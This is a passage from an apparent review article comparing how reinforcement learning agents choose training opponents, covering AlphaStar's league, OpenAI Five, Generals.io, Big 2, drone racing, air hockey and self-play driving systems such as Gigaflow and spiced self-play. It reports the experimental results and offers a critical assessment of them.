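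League exploiters play against all the frozen players to find strategies that no player in the league can beat. They join the league under a similar rule, but return to the human-trained network only a quarter of the time.

These resets are an important difference from the nine rounds of attack and defence in Go, where each adversary started from the previous one and kept building rings. An exploiter that starts afresh is more likely to find a new attack. Vinyals and colleagues observed that their exploiters quickly tried different combinations of units, while the main agents did not.

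### Choosing opponents by difficulty

AlphaStar chooses among the frozen players by prioritized fictitious self-play. Agent $A$ meets the frozen player $B$ with probability

$$\frac{f(\Pr[A \text{ beats } B])}{\sum_{C} f(\Pr[A \text{ beats } C])}$$

where the sum runs over all candidate opponents $C$. The usual weighting is $f(x) = (1-x)^p$, which favours the opponents that beat $A$ most often, and a larger $p$ favours them more strongly. Main exploiters and struggling main agents use $f(x) = x(1-x)$, which favours opponents of about the same strength.

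Suppose an agent beats three opponents in 95%, 50% and 20% of games. With $p = 2$, it meets them in 0.3%, 28% and 72% of its games, compared with 10%, 55% and 35% under the other weighting and a third each under fictitious self-play. An agent trained on equal shares could do well on average by beating the first two easily, even if it kept losing to the third. Under the usual weighting, those losses lower its average much more. This pushes the agent towards having no bad match-up, which is closer to having low exploitability.

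### What each part contributed

To measure how much each part contributed, Vinyals and colleagues ran smaller experiments on a single map, with both sides playing Protoss and only a fraction of the full training. They rated the agents on the Elo scale, where stronger players score higher and a program that does nothing scores 0.

Main agents that trained without any exploiters reached 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The researchers also compared whole leagues on a measure related to exploitability, in which each league plays its best mixture of players against a rival's best mixture. The gain was much larger on this measure, from 6% with main agents alone to 35% with main exploiters and 62% with both kinds of exploiter.

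These figures probably make the full league look somewhat better than it is. The test opponents included 20 early league exploiters from DeepMind's main training run, so an agent that had practised against league exploiters faced familiar kinds of play. Exploiters are also extra networks to train, and Zhang and colleagues note that they add a lot of computation. Some of the gain might come from that extra computation.

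A separate experiment changed how agents without exploiters chose their opponents.

| Training opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against own past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Past versions, drawn evenly | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, harder ones favoured | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest copy only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half latest copy, half harder past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Agents that played only their latest copy were rated just 21 points below those that played the mixture. But their lowest win rate against any earlier version of themselves, averaged over training, was 46%, compared with 71% for the mixture. This forgetting barely shows in an overall rating. Agents that played only past versions learned slowly, which fits the objection that many past versions are too weak to teach the current agent anything.

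Human data mattered most. Without it, the agent reached only 149, well below the 418 of the game's "very easy" computer opponent. The human-trained network scored 936 with no reinforcement learning. Using that network only as the starting point for reinforcement learning gave 1,020. Adding the penalty for departing from it raised the score to 1,400, and adding the rewards for following human strategies raised it to 1,540. Longer training without human data might have narrowed this gap of nearly 1,400 points somewhat, but the gap is about five times what the exploiters added.

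Starting from the human-trained network accounts for 871 of those points, which may reflect a head start in skill as much as variety. Holding the agent to a range of human strategies throughout training added the other 520. This second gain is better evidence that variety helps because the recordings never changed, although the agent's opponents kept changing during training.

### Cycles inside the league

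Vinyals and colleagues looked for rock-paper-scissors cycles among the league's Protoss players, in which each player beat the next in at least 70% of games. They found about 3 million cycles that involved at least one exploiter, but only around 200 that involved main agents alone. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones.

This fits the spinning-top account, in which the strongest players form few cycles. But each main agent had trained against its predecessors, so its wins over them are unsurprising. The count also cannot include strategies that no player in the league discovered.

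Vinyals and colleagues also tested the main agents against 17 held-out opponents, each trained to follow a hand-picked strategy such as an early rush or early flying units. The main agents beat more and more of them as training went on. The main exploiters became less successful, which suggests that weaknesses were getting harder to find. But they had at most 4 billion steps to find one before starting again, and some of the Go adversaries made little progress for a long time before they succeeded.

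### AlphaStar on the public ladder

All of these ratings come from games between programs trained in much the same way, and such programs can overlook the same strategies. A public trial adds human opponents who learned the game independently and have their own strategies.

AlphaStar played on Battle.net, the game's official matchmaking service, with a limited action rate and a camera view similar to a human player's. The final agents played 30 games with each race, winning 25 as Protoss, 18 as Terran and 18 as Zerg. They were rated above 99.8% of ranked players on the European server and reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races.

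The researchers kept AlphaStar anonymous and used several accounts to make it harder to recognize. They stopped an earlier round of tests after 50 games because players had identified AlphaStar. Anonymity was a sensible way to measure its strength under ordinary conditions, but it prevented opponents from studying the agent and planning how to beat it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the trial does not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar is under repeated play.

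In a demonstration in December 2018, a preliminary version of AlphaStar beat two professionals, Grzegorz Komincz and Dario Wünsch, 5–0 each. It had a wider view of the map and could act more freely than the final version. Komincz then won a follow-up game against an early prototype that had to use a camera. Because this was a single game and the agent had changed, it is weak evidence about whether he had learned how to beat it.

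### OpenAI Five takes on all comers

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a game between two teams of five players who each control one hero. Its pool of training opponents was much simpler than AlphaStar's league. It played its latest copy in 80% of games and past versions in the other 20%, favouring those that still gave it trouble. It had no separate exploiters and used no human games. But Vinyals and colleagues point out that OpenAI simplified some of the rules, limited the choice of heroes, and wrote parts of the agent's behaviour by hand.

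In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions. OpenAI then let the public play against the agent for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. The 42 defeats came from 29 teams, so at least one team won more than once.

Players knew what they were playing and could try again, so this was a better search for weaknesses than AlphaStar's anonymous trial. But we cannot tell from the win rate alone whether the 42 defeats were scattered accidents or whether a few teams had found a strategy that worked reliably. Even a strategy that beat the agent every time would barely lower its win rate if hardly anyone thought of it. Four days is also a short time to find one, and human teams cannot play the huge number of games that an adversary does in training.

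### Generals.io without a league

Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether an agent could train without past opponents. Generals.io is a much simpler strategy game on a grid of up to 23 by 23 squares. Each player's army grows over time, and the aim is to capture the enemy general's square. As in StarCraft, players see only the area near their own territory.

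The agent started from random play and trained only against its current copy, with no human games. Its reward depended only on whether it won or lost. At first the two generals began a few squares apart, so that even random moves sometimes captured one, and the distance grew in stages as the agent improved. A bonus for varied choices discouraged it from settling too early on a narrow strategy. Training took seven days on four GPUs.

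Straka and colleagues released a running average of the network's weights over roughly the last thousand rounds of training, rather than the newest network. In direct games, this averaged network was stronger than the newest one by 65 Elo points on average after the early stages, and still by 32 near the end of training. The researchers suggest that it retains skills against opponents that the newest network no longer meets. Weight averaging resembles the averaging in fictitious play, but it is not the same as mixing past strategies, and Robinson's theorem does not cover it.

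Straka and colleagues then put the agent on the game's public ladder for two months, from April to June 2026, without changing the agent. It came first in all ten weekly rankings and won 946 of 1,147 games. When they recalculated everyone's ratings from 173,776 games, the agent came first under every method they tried. Its lead was less certain when ratings depended heavily on recent games. In the most extreme case, there was a 25% chance that some other player was at least as strong.

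Players could face the same agent far more often in this trial than in AlphaStar's. The player whom the community regards as the best of all time played the same frozen agent 256 times up to September 2026 and won 67 games. Another leading player won 18 of 50. Anyone could also study the agent by watching recordings of its games. The agent won 12 of the 15 games it played against these two players after the two-month trial, so there is no sign that either had found a reliable way to beat it.

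So a league is not necessary for reaching the top of a strategy game with hidden information. Straka and colleagues did not train a league for comparison, so we don't know whether one would have made their agent more robust. Their agent beat an earlier program, zero v3, by 22 games to 1, with the one loss due to a connection failure. Zero v3 had learned from human games and from playing within a group of three models, but the two programs also differ in network design and training. When zero v3's developers tried simple self-play without extra rewards for gaining land and troops, it led to an overly aggressive and exploitable strategy.

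Straka and colleagues also cite a study by Rudolph and colleagues that measured exploitability directly on standard benchmark games with hidden information. A carefully tuned learner, with a simple term added to stabilize training, matched or beat policy-space response oracles and a neural version of fictitious self-play. This is better evidence against the need for a population than any ladder result, but it comes from benchmark games, and exploitability can't feasibly be measured exactly in a game as large as StarCraft.

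### A small comparison in Big 2

In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, Patwa (2026) directly compared agents trained against different opponents. Big 2 is a card game in which four players race to get rid of their cards. One set of agents trained against their own latest copy, another against a mixture that included up to 20 saved past versions, and a third against a rule-based player called Smart. Each trained for 320,000 games, which took less than a day on a laptop. Patwa then tested the agents against three different rule-based players. Each test game put one agent against three copies of the same rule-based player, so an agent as strong as its opponents would win 25% of games.

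| Training opponents | Win rate against Random | Against Greedy | Against Smart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest copy | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| Saved versions | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| Smart only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |

Training against the latest copy gave the best results, even against Smart, which the third agent had faced in every training game. Patwa suggests that a fixed opponent keeps leading to the same few situations, while copies of the learner stay close to its level. Old versions make mistakes the learner already knows how to punish, so playing them uses up a small training budget.

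The lead over saved versions is weak evidence, because each result comes from a single training run and 1,000 test games, and a gap of about three percentage points could easily be chance. A second learning algorithm showed gaps of four to six points in the same direction. But the comparison is also flawed, because an agent training against its latest copy got more training data from each game. It learned from the decisions of all four players, since all four were the current network, while the other agents did not learn from the moves of their past versions or of Smart.

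### High rank and low exploitability

The results from Generals.io and Big 2 are more consistent with AlphaStar's than they first appear. In DeepMind's AlphaStar experiments, agents that played only their latest copy were nearly as strong overall as those that also played past versions. The clear differences were in the worst match-ups and in the comparison of whole leagues. A ladder mostly measures overall strength, so it would be a poor test of what a league adds.

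A high ranking can hide serious weaknesses. In the KataGo case, Pelrine learned to beat a top-ranked bot by studying a trained adversary's games. Strong human players may face a program hundreds of times without finding such an attack, then use it easily after seeing how a computer does it.

Straka and colleagues did not train an adversary against their Generals.io agent, and AlphaStar's exploiters were part of its training rather than an independent test of the finished program. An independent test would be fairly easy to run for Generals.io, since the researchers have released their training code and a simulator that runs over 40 million turns per second on one graphics processor. To find out what a league adds, they would also need to train a second agent in a league with the same total compute, then test both agents against adversaries given equal resources.

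## Drone racing and air hockey: training methods compared under the same conditions

In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained drone-racing policies in five ways with the same simulator and learning algorithm. This came close to a fair comparison of the opponents used in training, which requires agents that differ in little else. They raced the policies against each other in simulation and flew one of them against a human champion.

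### The race and the reward

The track is 75 metres long and has seven gates, and a race lasts three laps. The policy sets the drone's total thrust and rotation rate 50 times a second. In the multi-drone versions, the policy observes the drone's own motion, the next two gates, and the relative position and velocity of every other drone.

At each step, the drone gains 1 point for every metre it gets closer to the next gate and a tiny bonus for its place in the race. It loses points for rotating fast and for coming within 20 centimetres of another drone. A crash usually ends its race and brings a further penalty. With four drones, the leader's bonus is 0.01 per step and the last drone's is 0.0025, while flying straight at a gate at 20 metres per second earns 0.4. The agents therefore learn mostly to fly fast without crashing.

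Unlike Go or StarCraft, drone racing is not zero-sum, because two drones that collide both lose. The guarantee for fictitious play in zero-sum games therefore does not apply. A robust racer has to share the track with drones whose behavior is unfamiliar.

Training also used domain randomization, which draws each episode's conditions at random from a set range. The drone's mass varied by up to 5% either way, and its thrust and drag by up to 10%. Its commands arrived up to 40 milliseconds late. The simulator also included a rough model of downwash, the air that a drone's propellers push onto anything flying below.

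### Five ways to train

Single-agent policies train alone and cannot observe other drones. Independent learners train in groups of four, each with its own network, and all four learn from racing each other. Fictitious self-play trains one learner against its own past versions. League training adds other kinds of opponent, using a simplified version of AlphaStar's league without exploiters.

The last regime is the same league without the attention encoder, the part of the network that processes the other drones. The encoder condenses any number of opponents into a fixed-size summary that doesn't depend on their order. The researchers replaced it with a plain list that has room for ten opponents and filled the empty places with zeros.

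The league draws opponents from saved versions of the learner with 75% probability, and otherwise from a fixed pool of 20 policies. It saves a version every 100 rounds of training, about 55 in all, and draws the $k$-th oldest with probability proportional to $k^{0.9}$. By the end, the newest version is about 37 times as likely to be drawn as the oldest, but accounts for only 3.4% of the draws from saved versions. The fixed pool holds four single-agent policies, which fly fast and ignore opponents, and 16 policies saved at various stages from four independent learners.

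Those 20 policies never change, so comparing the league with fictitious self-play shows the effect of extra variety when the added opponents are not learning. The league run took about 27 hours on one graphics processor, excluding the time spent training the pool.

### Speed and safety in 64,000 races

For the main test, Geles and colleagues took four saved policies from each training method, drew 1,000 line-ups of four, and raced each line-up from 64 different starting arrangements. Single-agent policies were the fastest, averaging 4.93 seconds per lap, but they failed to finish most of their races. Independent learners averaged 5.02 seconds and crashed less often. Fictitious self-play averaged 5.06 seconds, with a completion rate of about 80%. The league had the highest completion rate and, at 4.96 seconds, was also faster than fictitious self-play.

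Single-agent policies still took the largest share of first places, and the researchers accept that these policies may be the better choice if only winning counts. The league's advantage is that it finished consistently and rarely came last.

The choice of test opponents also favours the league. Eight of the 20 test policies were single-agent policies or independent learners. The league agents had practised against both kinds, while the fictitious self-play agents had practised against neither. Geles and colleagues describe some of the test strategies as new to the agents, but do not say whether the eight policies differ from those in the league's pool. A drone flown by a hand-written controller or by another team's policy would have been a better test.

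### Racing against copies

In another test, each policy raced against copies of itself, with up to eight drones on the track. The league agent had trained with at most four.

Copies of a single-agent policy all choose the same racing line and start at equal distances from the first gate, so they tend to reach it together. With four drones, the chance of a collision there was 85%. Averaged over all numbers of drones, single-agent policies crashed 77.99% of the time and the league's policies 23.30%. But this gap is weak evidence about the effect of varied opponents, because the single-agent policies could not see the other drones.

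Independent learners are a fairer baseline, since they observe their opponents through the same encoder. They hardly ever collided when racing their training partners, because the four had settled on compatible racing lines and each could avoid the others by keeping to its own. When four copies of one learner race, they all try to take the same line, and average completion drops to about 60%. Agents in cooperative games overfit to their training partners in the same way. Although the other drones had been changing throughout training, this did not teach the learners to cope with an unfamiliar one.

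In races between four copies of the same agent, agents trained with fictitious self-play and agents trained in the league both completed about 90% of the race. As the number of drones grew, completion fell less for the league agents, though it still dropped to 56% with eight drones. This is stronger evidence for training against varied opponents than the mixed races provide, because practice against single-agent policies does not directly help when every opponent is a copy of the agent, and the fictitious self-play agents had spent more of their training against their own past versions.

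Without the encoder, the league-trained agent did worse than the single-agent baseline and hit gates more often than it hit other drones. Part of the league's lead over single-agent training therefore depends on the network's design. The encoder cannot explain the differences between independent learners, fictitious self-play and the full league, because all three used it. When Geles and colleagues lowered the penalty for flying close to other drones, the league agents flew faster but completed less of the race.

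### Nine races against one champion

The physical races used the simulator-trained policy unchanged. The human pilot was Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss national champion, who knew the track and had two hours of practice. In the table, each drone in each race counts as one trial, and completion is the average share of the 21 gates passed before a crash.

| Race | Pilot | Trials | Completion | Best finish |
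|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | League | 13 | 100% | 16.1 s |
| Alone | Schaepper | 10 | 100% | 17.1 s |
| Two league drones | League | 6 | 100% | 16.3 s |
| Three league drones | League | 9 | 100% | 16.2 s |
| Four league drones | League | 12 | 90.9% | 16.8 s |
| One against Schaepper | League | 5 | 100% | 16.3 s |
| One against Schaepper | Schaepper | 5 | 53.3% | 17.1 s |
| Three against Schaepper | League | 12 | 91.7% | 16.6 s |
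| Three against Schaepper | Schaepper | 4 | 58.3% | 25.8 s |

Schaepper usually trailed and took bigger and bigger risks to catch up, often hitting a gate or losing control. He finished ahead of a league drone in only one race, coming second after two of them collided. His drone touched a league drone once, in a one-on-one race.

These are nine races against one person, Schaepper, who had less information than the policy. He flew using his drone's camera, whereas a motion-capture system gave the policy the position and velocity of every drone. Some of his trouble in a crowd may come from not seeing the drones around him.

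Geles and colleagues claim that training with diverse artificial agents leads to safer interaction with humans, but their physical races don't compare training methods, because only the league policy raced Schaepper. A drone well ahead of its human opponent also has little chance to hit him. In earlier duels against champions, a drone trained alone led from start to finish in every race it completed.

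Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) compared training methods on physical drones in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*. They trained two drones together, giving 10 points for passing a gate while leading, 5 for passing it while behind, and 50 for completing the lap first. They report that these policies transferred to real drones more reliably than policies trained alone and rewarded for progress along the track, although both used the same simulator and randomization. The two methods differed in their rewards as well as in whether the drones had opponents. They also report "some degree of generalization" to opponents the drones had not met in training, but this is a modest claim and covers only two-drone races.

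### Latest opponent or past opponents

The racing study does not isolate what past opponents add. Independent learners faced only the current versions of three other networks, while fictitious self-play used past versions of the learner itself, so the two regimes differ in more than the age of the opponents. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* offers a closer comparison, in simulation. Three pursuers have ten seconds to catch an evading drone in nets hung beneath them. One team of pursuers trained against a scripted evader, another against the latest version of an evader that was also learning, and a third against a mixture. The third team played half its games against the latest evader and half against past ones, with the harder ones favoured. The researchers then ran 10,000 episodes for each pairing of pursuers and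 evader, with these catch rates:

| Pursuers trained against | Scripted evader | Evader trained on scripted pursuers | Evader trained on latest pursuers | Evader trained on a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted evader | 65.2% | 43.9% | 23.0% | 3.5% |
| Latest evader | 69.3% | 62.5% | 50.9% | 22.5% |
| Latest and past evaders | 88.1% | 91.3% | 93.3% | 88.4% |

The pursuers trained only on the scripted evader did badly against the evader from the mixture, crashing in 84% of those episodes. They were not even the best at catching the scripted evader, although part of the gap arises because the scripted evader often crashed before they could catch it.

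The third team had an advantage in the last column because it had trained against versions of that evader. The first two columns compare the second and third teams more fairly, since neither had trained against those evaders. The mixture clearly wins in both. Adding past versions to the latest copy barely changed overall ratings in DeepMind's StarCraft experiments, but here it also made a large difference to overall performance. However, the same researchers built both the pursuers and the evaders, and nobody has yet tried these policies on physical drones.

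### Air hockey with a contestant as judge

In *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by contrast, training against a single opponent gave better results against that opponent. The agent trained only on the baseline, a program supplied by the organizers of a competition, beat it 14.5 to 0.1, while the self-play agent, which had the same algorithm and settings, beat it 6.1 to 0.2. But when the two agents played each other, the self-play agent won 14.3 to 0.7.

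The self-play agent trained against opponents drawn at random from a pool of up to 25 frozen players. A new version of the agent joined the pool every 1,000 episodes, replacing a random member once the pool was full. For the competition, the researcher filled the pool in advance with the baseline and three sets of eight saved versions, one set each from an aggressive, a defensive and a balanced agent.

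Both agents learned largely from imagined play generated by a learned model of the game. The researcher had hoped that the randomness in this imagined play would prepare an agent for unfamiliar opponents without self-play. The agent trained without self-play lost heavily, which counts against that idea.

The defeat shows that the agent trained against the baseline could not beat one strong, unfamiliar opponent. It doesn't show that the self-play agent is robust in general, because the comparison relied only on a match between the two agents. The losing agent may play so badly against anything other than the baseline that almost any competent opponent would have beaten it. Testing both agents against a third player that neither had trained against would be a better comparison.

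### The tournament

*A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge* (Liu, Günster and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of seven teams over two rounds of simulated matches. The self-play entry, which could switch between three playing styles depending on the score, came second with seven wins and four losses.

Its goal record was much worse, with 31 scored and 97 conceded. It lost 2–13 and 0–23 to the winning team, AiRLIHockey, and 8–24 and 4–23 to Air-HocKIT, which finished third. It got two of its seven wins despite trailing 1–7 and 2–6, because its opponents had broken too many of the safety limits on how the robot could move.

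Neither of the teams that beat the self-play entry relied on self-play. AiRLIHockey planned its shots with a model of how the puck moves, and Air-HocKIT used reinforcement learning to train five separate skills, with hand-written rules for switching between them. Air-HocKIT still finished below the self-play entry, partly because a faulty policy made it lose matches in the first round.

The self-play agent may have lost because it was a weaker player rather than because it was brittle. In the qualifying stage, its team scored in 14.4% of attempts at a set shooting task, compared with 54.9% for AiRLIHockey and 52.2% for Air-HocKIT. Liu and colleagues warn that their sample is small. The agent trained only on the baseline did not enter the tournament, so the results cannot show how much self-play helped against outside opponents.

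## Driving: self-play at large scale and thirty minutes of human data

A collision hurts both parties in driving, as it does in drone racing, but a driver also has to follow the conventions that strangers on the road share. Copies of one policy can settle on conventions that people don't use, the same problem that self-trained agents have with new partners in cooperative games. Researchers have tried to prevent this by filling simulated roads with copies that behave very differently from one another, and by adding a small amount of recorded human driving.

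### One network for every road user

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a driving policy only against varied copies of itself. Their simulator, Gigaflow, built at Apple, runs 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. The current version of a single neural network controls every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian, with no league or archive of past versions.

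The variety comes from settings that the simulator draws at random for each agent, including its size (from 0.8 to 7 metres long), its destination, and how strongly it responds to the throttle and steering. Every agent gains reward for reaching its goals and loses it for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights and harsh manoeuvres, but the weights on these, also drawn at random, differ widely between agents. The fixed part of the collision penalty, for example, ranges from 0 to 3. Some agents therefore drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic.

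The network receives the agent's own settings, which lets it produce many driving styles. It also receives the position, size and velocity of nearby road users, but not their goals or settings. An agent approaching a junction can't tell in advance whether another agent is inclined to run a red light, so it has to learn to cope with either kind. Up to 5% of agents also fail to see other vehicles at times, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason. The network learns from the experience of agents that encounter these faulty ones, but not from the faulty agents' own experience.

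A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes under ten days on eight GPUs. The simulator has only eight synthetic maps, with 136 km of road in total, which it stretches, skews and mirrors to make 128 variants. The self-play copies keep changing as they learn, but the range of settings is fixed from the start, so some of the variety in training doesn't depend on what the copies learn.

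Randomizing the reward does not guarantee that agents will behave differently. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, checked this in a similar system, where the collision weight ranged from 0 to 1. They found that low collision weights did produce more reckless driving. Pairs in which both vehicles had a weight below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs but 8% of collisions.

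### Results on three benchmarks

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one policy zero-shot on three benchmarks. CARLA has long routes with hand-designed hazards, such as a pedestrian suddenly stepping into the road. The nuPlan and Waymax tests last 8 to 14 seconds and use roads and starting positions from recorded traffic. All scores are out of 100, and the CARLA scores are averages over three sets of routes.

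| Benchmark | Gigaflow | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | 94.3 |

The Waymax score is the researchers' own formula, which combines distance driven with avoiding collisions and staying on the road. They filled gaps in the earlier methods' results with assumptions that favour those methods, so the lead is probably real.

The researchers also reviewed the policy's collisions on the two benchmarks based on recorded traffic. It had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenarios. Nine came from invalid starting positions or sensor noise, such as a road user appearing inside the car. Pedestrians who did not react caused four more, and other vehicles running red lights caused the last two. On Waymax, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. The researchers attributed 55.6% of these to unavoidable moves by other vehicles and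 41.7% to scenarios that began with a collision already under way. They judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. These are the developers' own judgments, although they released videos of the incidents.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe the recorded scenarios as tests "amidst human drivers", which is misleading because the other road users are mostly not human. On both benchmarks, a formula called the Intelligent Driver Model controls the other cars by adjusting each car's speed to the gap in front of it, though on Waymax those cars follow the paths of recorded drivers. The benchmarks are still a fair test with held-out road users, because the policy had never trained with this kind of traffic.

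### What "17.5 years between incidents" measures

The policy also averaged 17.5 years of driving, or over 3 million km, between incidents, meaning collisions or departures from the road. The researchers measured this in a modified version of the training simulator. Each world held 50 vehicles, all controlled by the same policy and set to drive safely. The vehicles' motion was not randomly disturbed, the traffic lights followed a conventional pattern, and the policy made decisions 15 times a second, compared with about three in training.

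The 17.5 years is the sum of at least 920,000 separate drives, since each episode lasted at most ten minutes. The result shows that careful copies of the policy very rarely collide with each other, which is useful for simulating traffic. It is much weaker evidence about how safely the policy would share the road with other drivers. The drone racers that had trained together also hardly ever collided, but they collided more often when they raced in a different line-up.

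The researchers compare the figure with a human average of about 829,000 km per police-reported crash in the United States. But human drivers share the road with drunk and distracted people, and drive in snow. A fair comparison would test the human and self-play drivers in the same traffic and weather.

### An attempt in Tartu

Sisask and colleagues tried to build a system similar to Gigaflow, aiming to eventually use it on a real car in Tartu, Estonia. Their policies had driving scores of 17 to 30 on the three CARLA route sets, compared with 92 to 99 for Gigaflow. On Waymax, their better model collided in 2.2% of scenarios, compared with 0.43% for Gigaflow.

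This was a loose replication. They trained on a map of Tartu, used networks about a tenth of the size, and gave their better model only 57 years of driving experience. Some of the gap also comes from differences in the rules. About 84% of the red-light violations they reviewed occurred when the light changed after the car had crossed the stop line, which CARLA penalizes and their simulator did not. In the other 16%, the car went around the stop line through the oncoming lane, exploiting a loophole in their simulator, which penalized only crossing a line in the car's own lane.

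The researchers also set up 63 scenes at junctions in which two copies of the policy were heading for a collision, one on a main road and one on a side road with a give-way line. The copies never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the scenes. Hiding the line from the policy changed the outcome in only one scene. The copies had a reliable way of deciding which car went first, but it apparently didn't depend on the road markings.

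Such a habit can fail with other drivers. In CARLA, the policy sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was coming towards it. Both braked in time to avoid a collision, but then neither moved out of the way. Sisask and colleagues list relying too much on other vehicles to cooperate among the likely reasons for the policy's low scores.

Varying how the vehicles handled clearly helped. The simulator changed each vehicle's response to steering and acceleration by up to 10% without giving the policy the new values. Sisask and colleagues report that without this variation, their models made no meaningful progress in CARLA, where vehicles handle differently.

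### More varied roads and road users

*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) criticizes Gigaflow for training on a few synthetic maps without construction zones, crash scenes or jaywalkers. Its own simulator, built at Applied Intuition, automatically generates all three on maps taken from Waymo's recordings, the four nuPlan cities and five CARLA towns. It also places a random mix of scripted road users on each map alongside the learning agents, and varies the vehicles' sizes, handling and rewards.

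Wu and colleagues report that one policy trained this way, without human demonstrations, came first on both the standard nuPlan test and InterPlan, a set of rare and highly interactive scenarios. The scripted road users add variety but do not learn. However, TerraZero also differs from Gigaflow in its maps, vehicle models and training method, so a better benchmark score does not show which change mattered. *SHRED* (2026) describes another attempt to make self-play more varied, by giving vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists separate dynamics, rewards and goals.

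It is also unclear how much the learning copies contribute. *DriveZero* (2026) compares a policy that controlled one car in training with policies that controlled that car and up to ten others. The best self-play version averaged 93.1 points over six tests, about the same as the single-car version, and self-play showed no consistent advantage. This evidence is weak because the self-play version trained for twice as many updates but with a quarter as many simulated worlds per processor.

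### Penalizing departures from human driving

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, object that Gigaflow needed nine reward terms and a lot of randomization to produce sensible driving. They use a simpler reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and rely on recorded human driving to supply the rest. Their method, spiced self-play, uses human regularization, which researchers had earlier applied to the board game Diplomacy. *SPACeR* (2025) had already regularized self-play with a large model trained on recorded traffic. Cornelisse and colleagues wanted to know how little human data would be enough.

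They first train a policy by behavioural cloning, which raises the probability of the actions that human drivers took in the recordings. The data come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of nine-second traffic scenarios. The researchers copy only the Waymo car, which an expert human was driving, so 200 scenarios give 30 minutes of demonstrations. They then freeze the clone and train a new policy from scratch by self-play, for 20 billion steps or about 63 years of driving. This takes 15 hours on one consumer GPU. The new policy minimizes

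$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \rho_{\pi_\theta}}\big[ D_{\text{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o)\big)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy being trained, $\theta$ its network weights, $\tau$ the frozen clone, and $o$ what a vehicle observes. The first term is the loss of proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that makes actions more likely if they brought more reward than expected and limits how much the policy changes in each update.

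The second term is the penalty for departing from the clone. It compares the two policies' action probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\tau\,\|\,\pi_\theta) = \sum_a \tau(a \mid o)\,\log\frac{\tau(a \mid o)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid o)}$$

This is zero when the probabilities match, and it grows quickly when the policy almost rules out an action the clone considers likely. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over $\rho_{\pi_\theta}$, the situations the policy encounters during self-play, so the penalty also applies in situations that never came up in the recordings. The constant $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. Cornelisse and colleagues use 0.075, and a value of 0 gives ordinary self-play.

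Suppose the clone would give way at a junction with 90% probability and go first with 10%. If the new policy gives way half the time, the divergence is 0.37, which adds about 0.03 to the loss. If it gives way only 1% of the time, the divergence is 3.82, which adds about 0.29. The policy can still learn to go first if that earns enough extra reward. But when both conventions work equally well among copies of the policy, the penalty favours the human one.

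The clone trained on 30 minutes of human data reaches its goal without colliding or leaving the road in only 37% of test scenarios, compared with 97% for the policy trained with it. So the clone mainly contributes human habits, and the policy learns most of its driving skill through self-play.

### What thirty minutes changed

To test compatibility with people, the researchers let the policy drive the Waymo car in 10,000 held-out scenarios while every other road user repeated its recorded movements. They counted a collision as the policy's fault if the other road user was in front and the car was moving towards it. They compared the policy with SMART, an imitation model trained on the whole dataset and then fine-tuned on its own simulated driving.

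| Method | Human driving | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Reached goal safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Spiced self-play | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Spiced self-play | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
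| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Adding thirty minutes of human driving data to self-play training cut at-fault collisions by two thirds and made the remaining ones less severe. The share of at-fault collisions that changed the car's velocity by more than 15 miles per hour fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. The risk of serious injury rises sharply at that threshold.

But the policy left the road more than twice as often, so it reached its goal safely only slightly more often than before. Part of the increase in off-road driving may come from copying people faithfully. When the researchers replayed the human drives in the simulator, the simulator counted 0.8% of them as leaving the road, and 1.2% after the movements were rounded to the actions available to the policy.

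Collisions that weren't the policy's fault also rose, from 0.6% to 1.3%. This may be because the new policy drives more slowly, averaging 6.4 seconds per scenario instead of 3.8, and a replayed car will hit a slower car in front of it. With only ten minutes of human data, total collisions were higher than with none.

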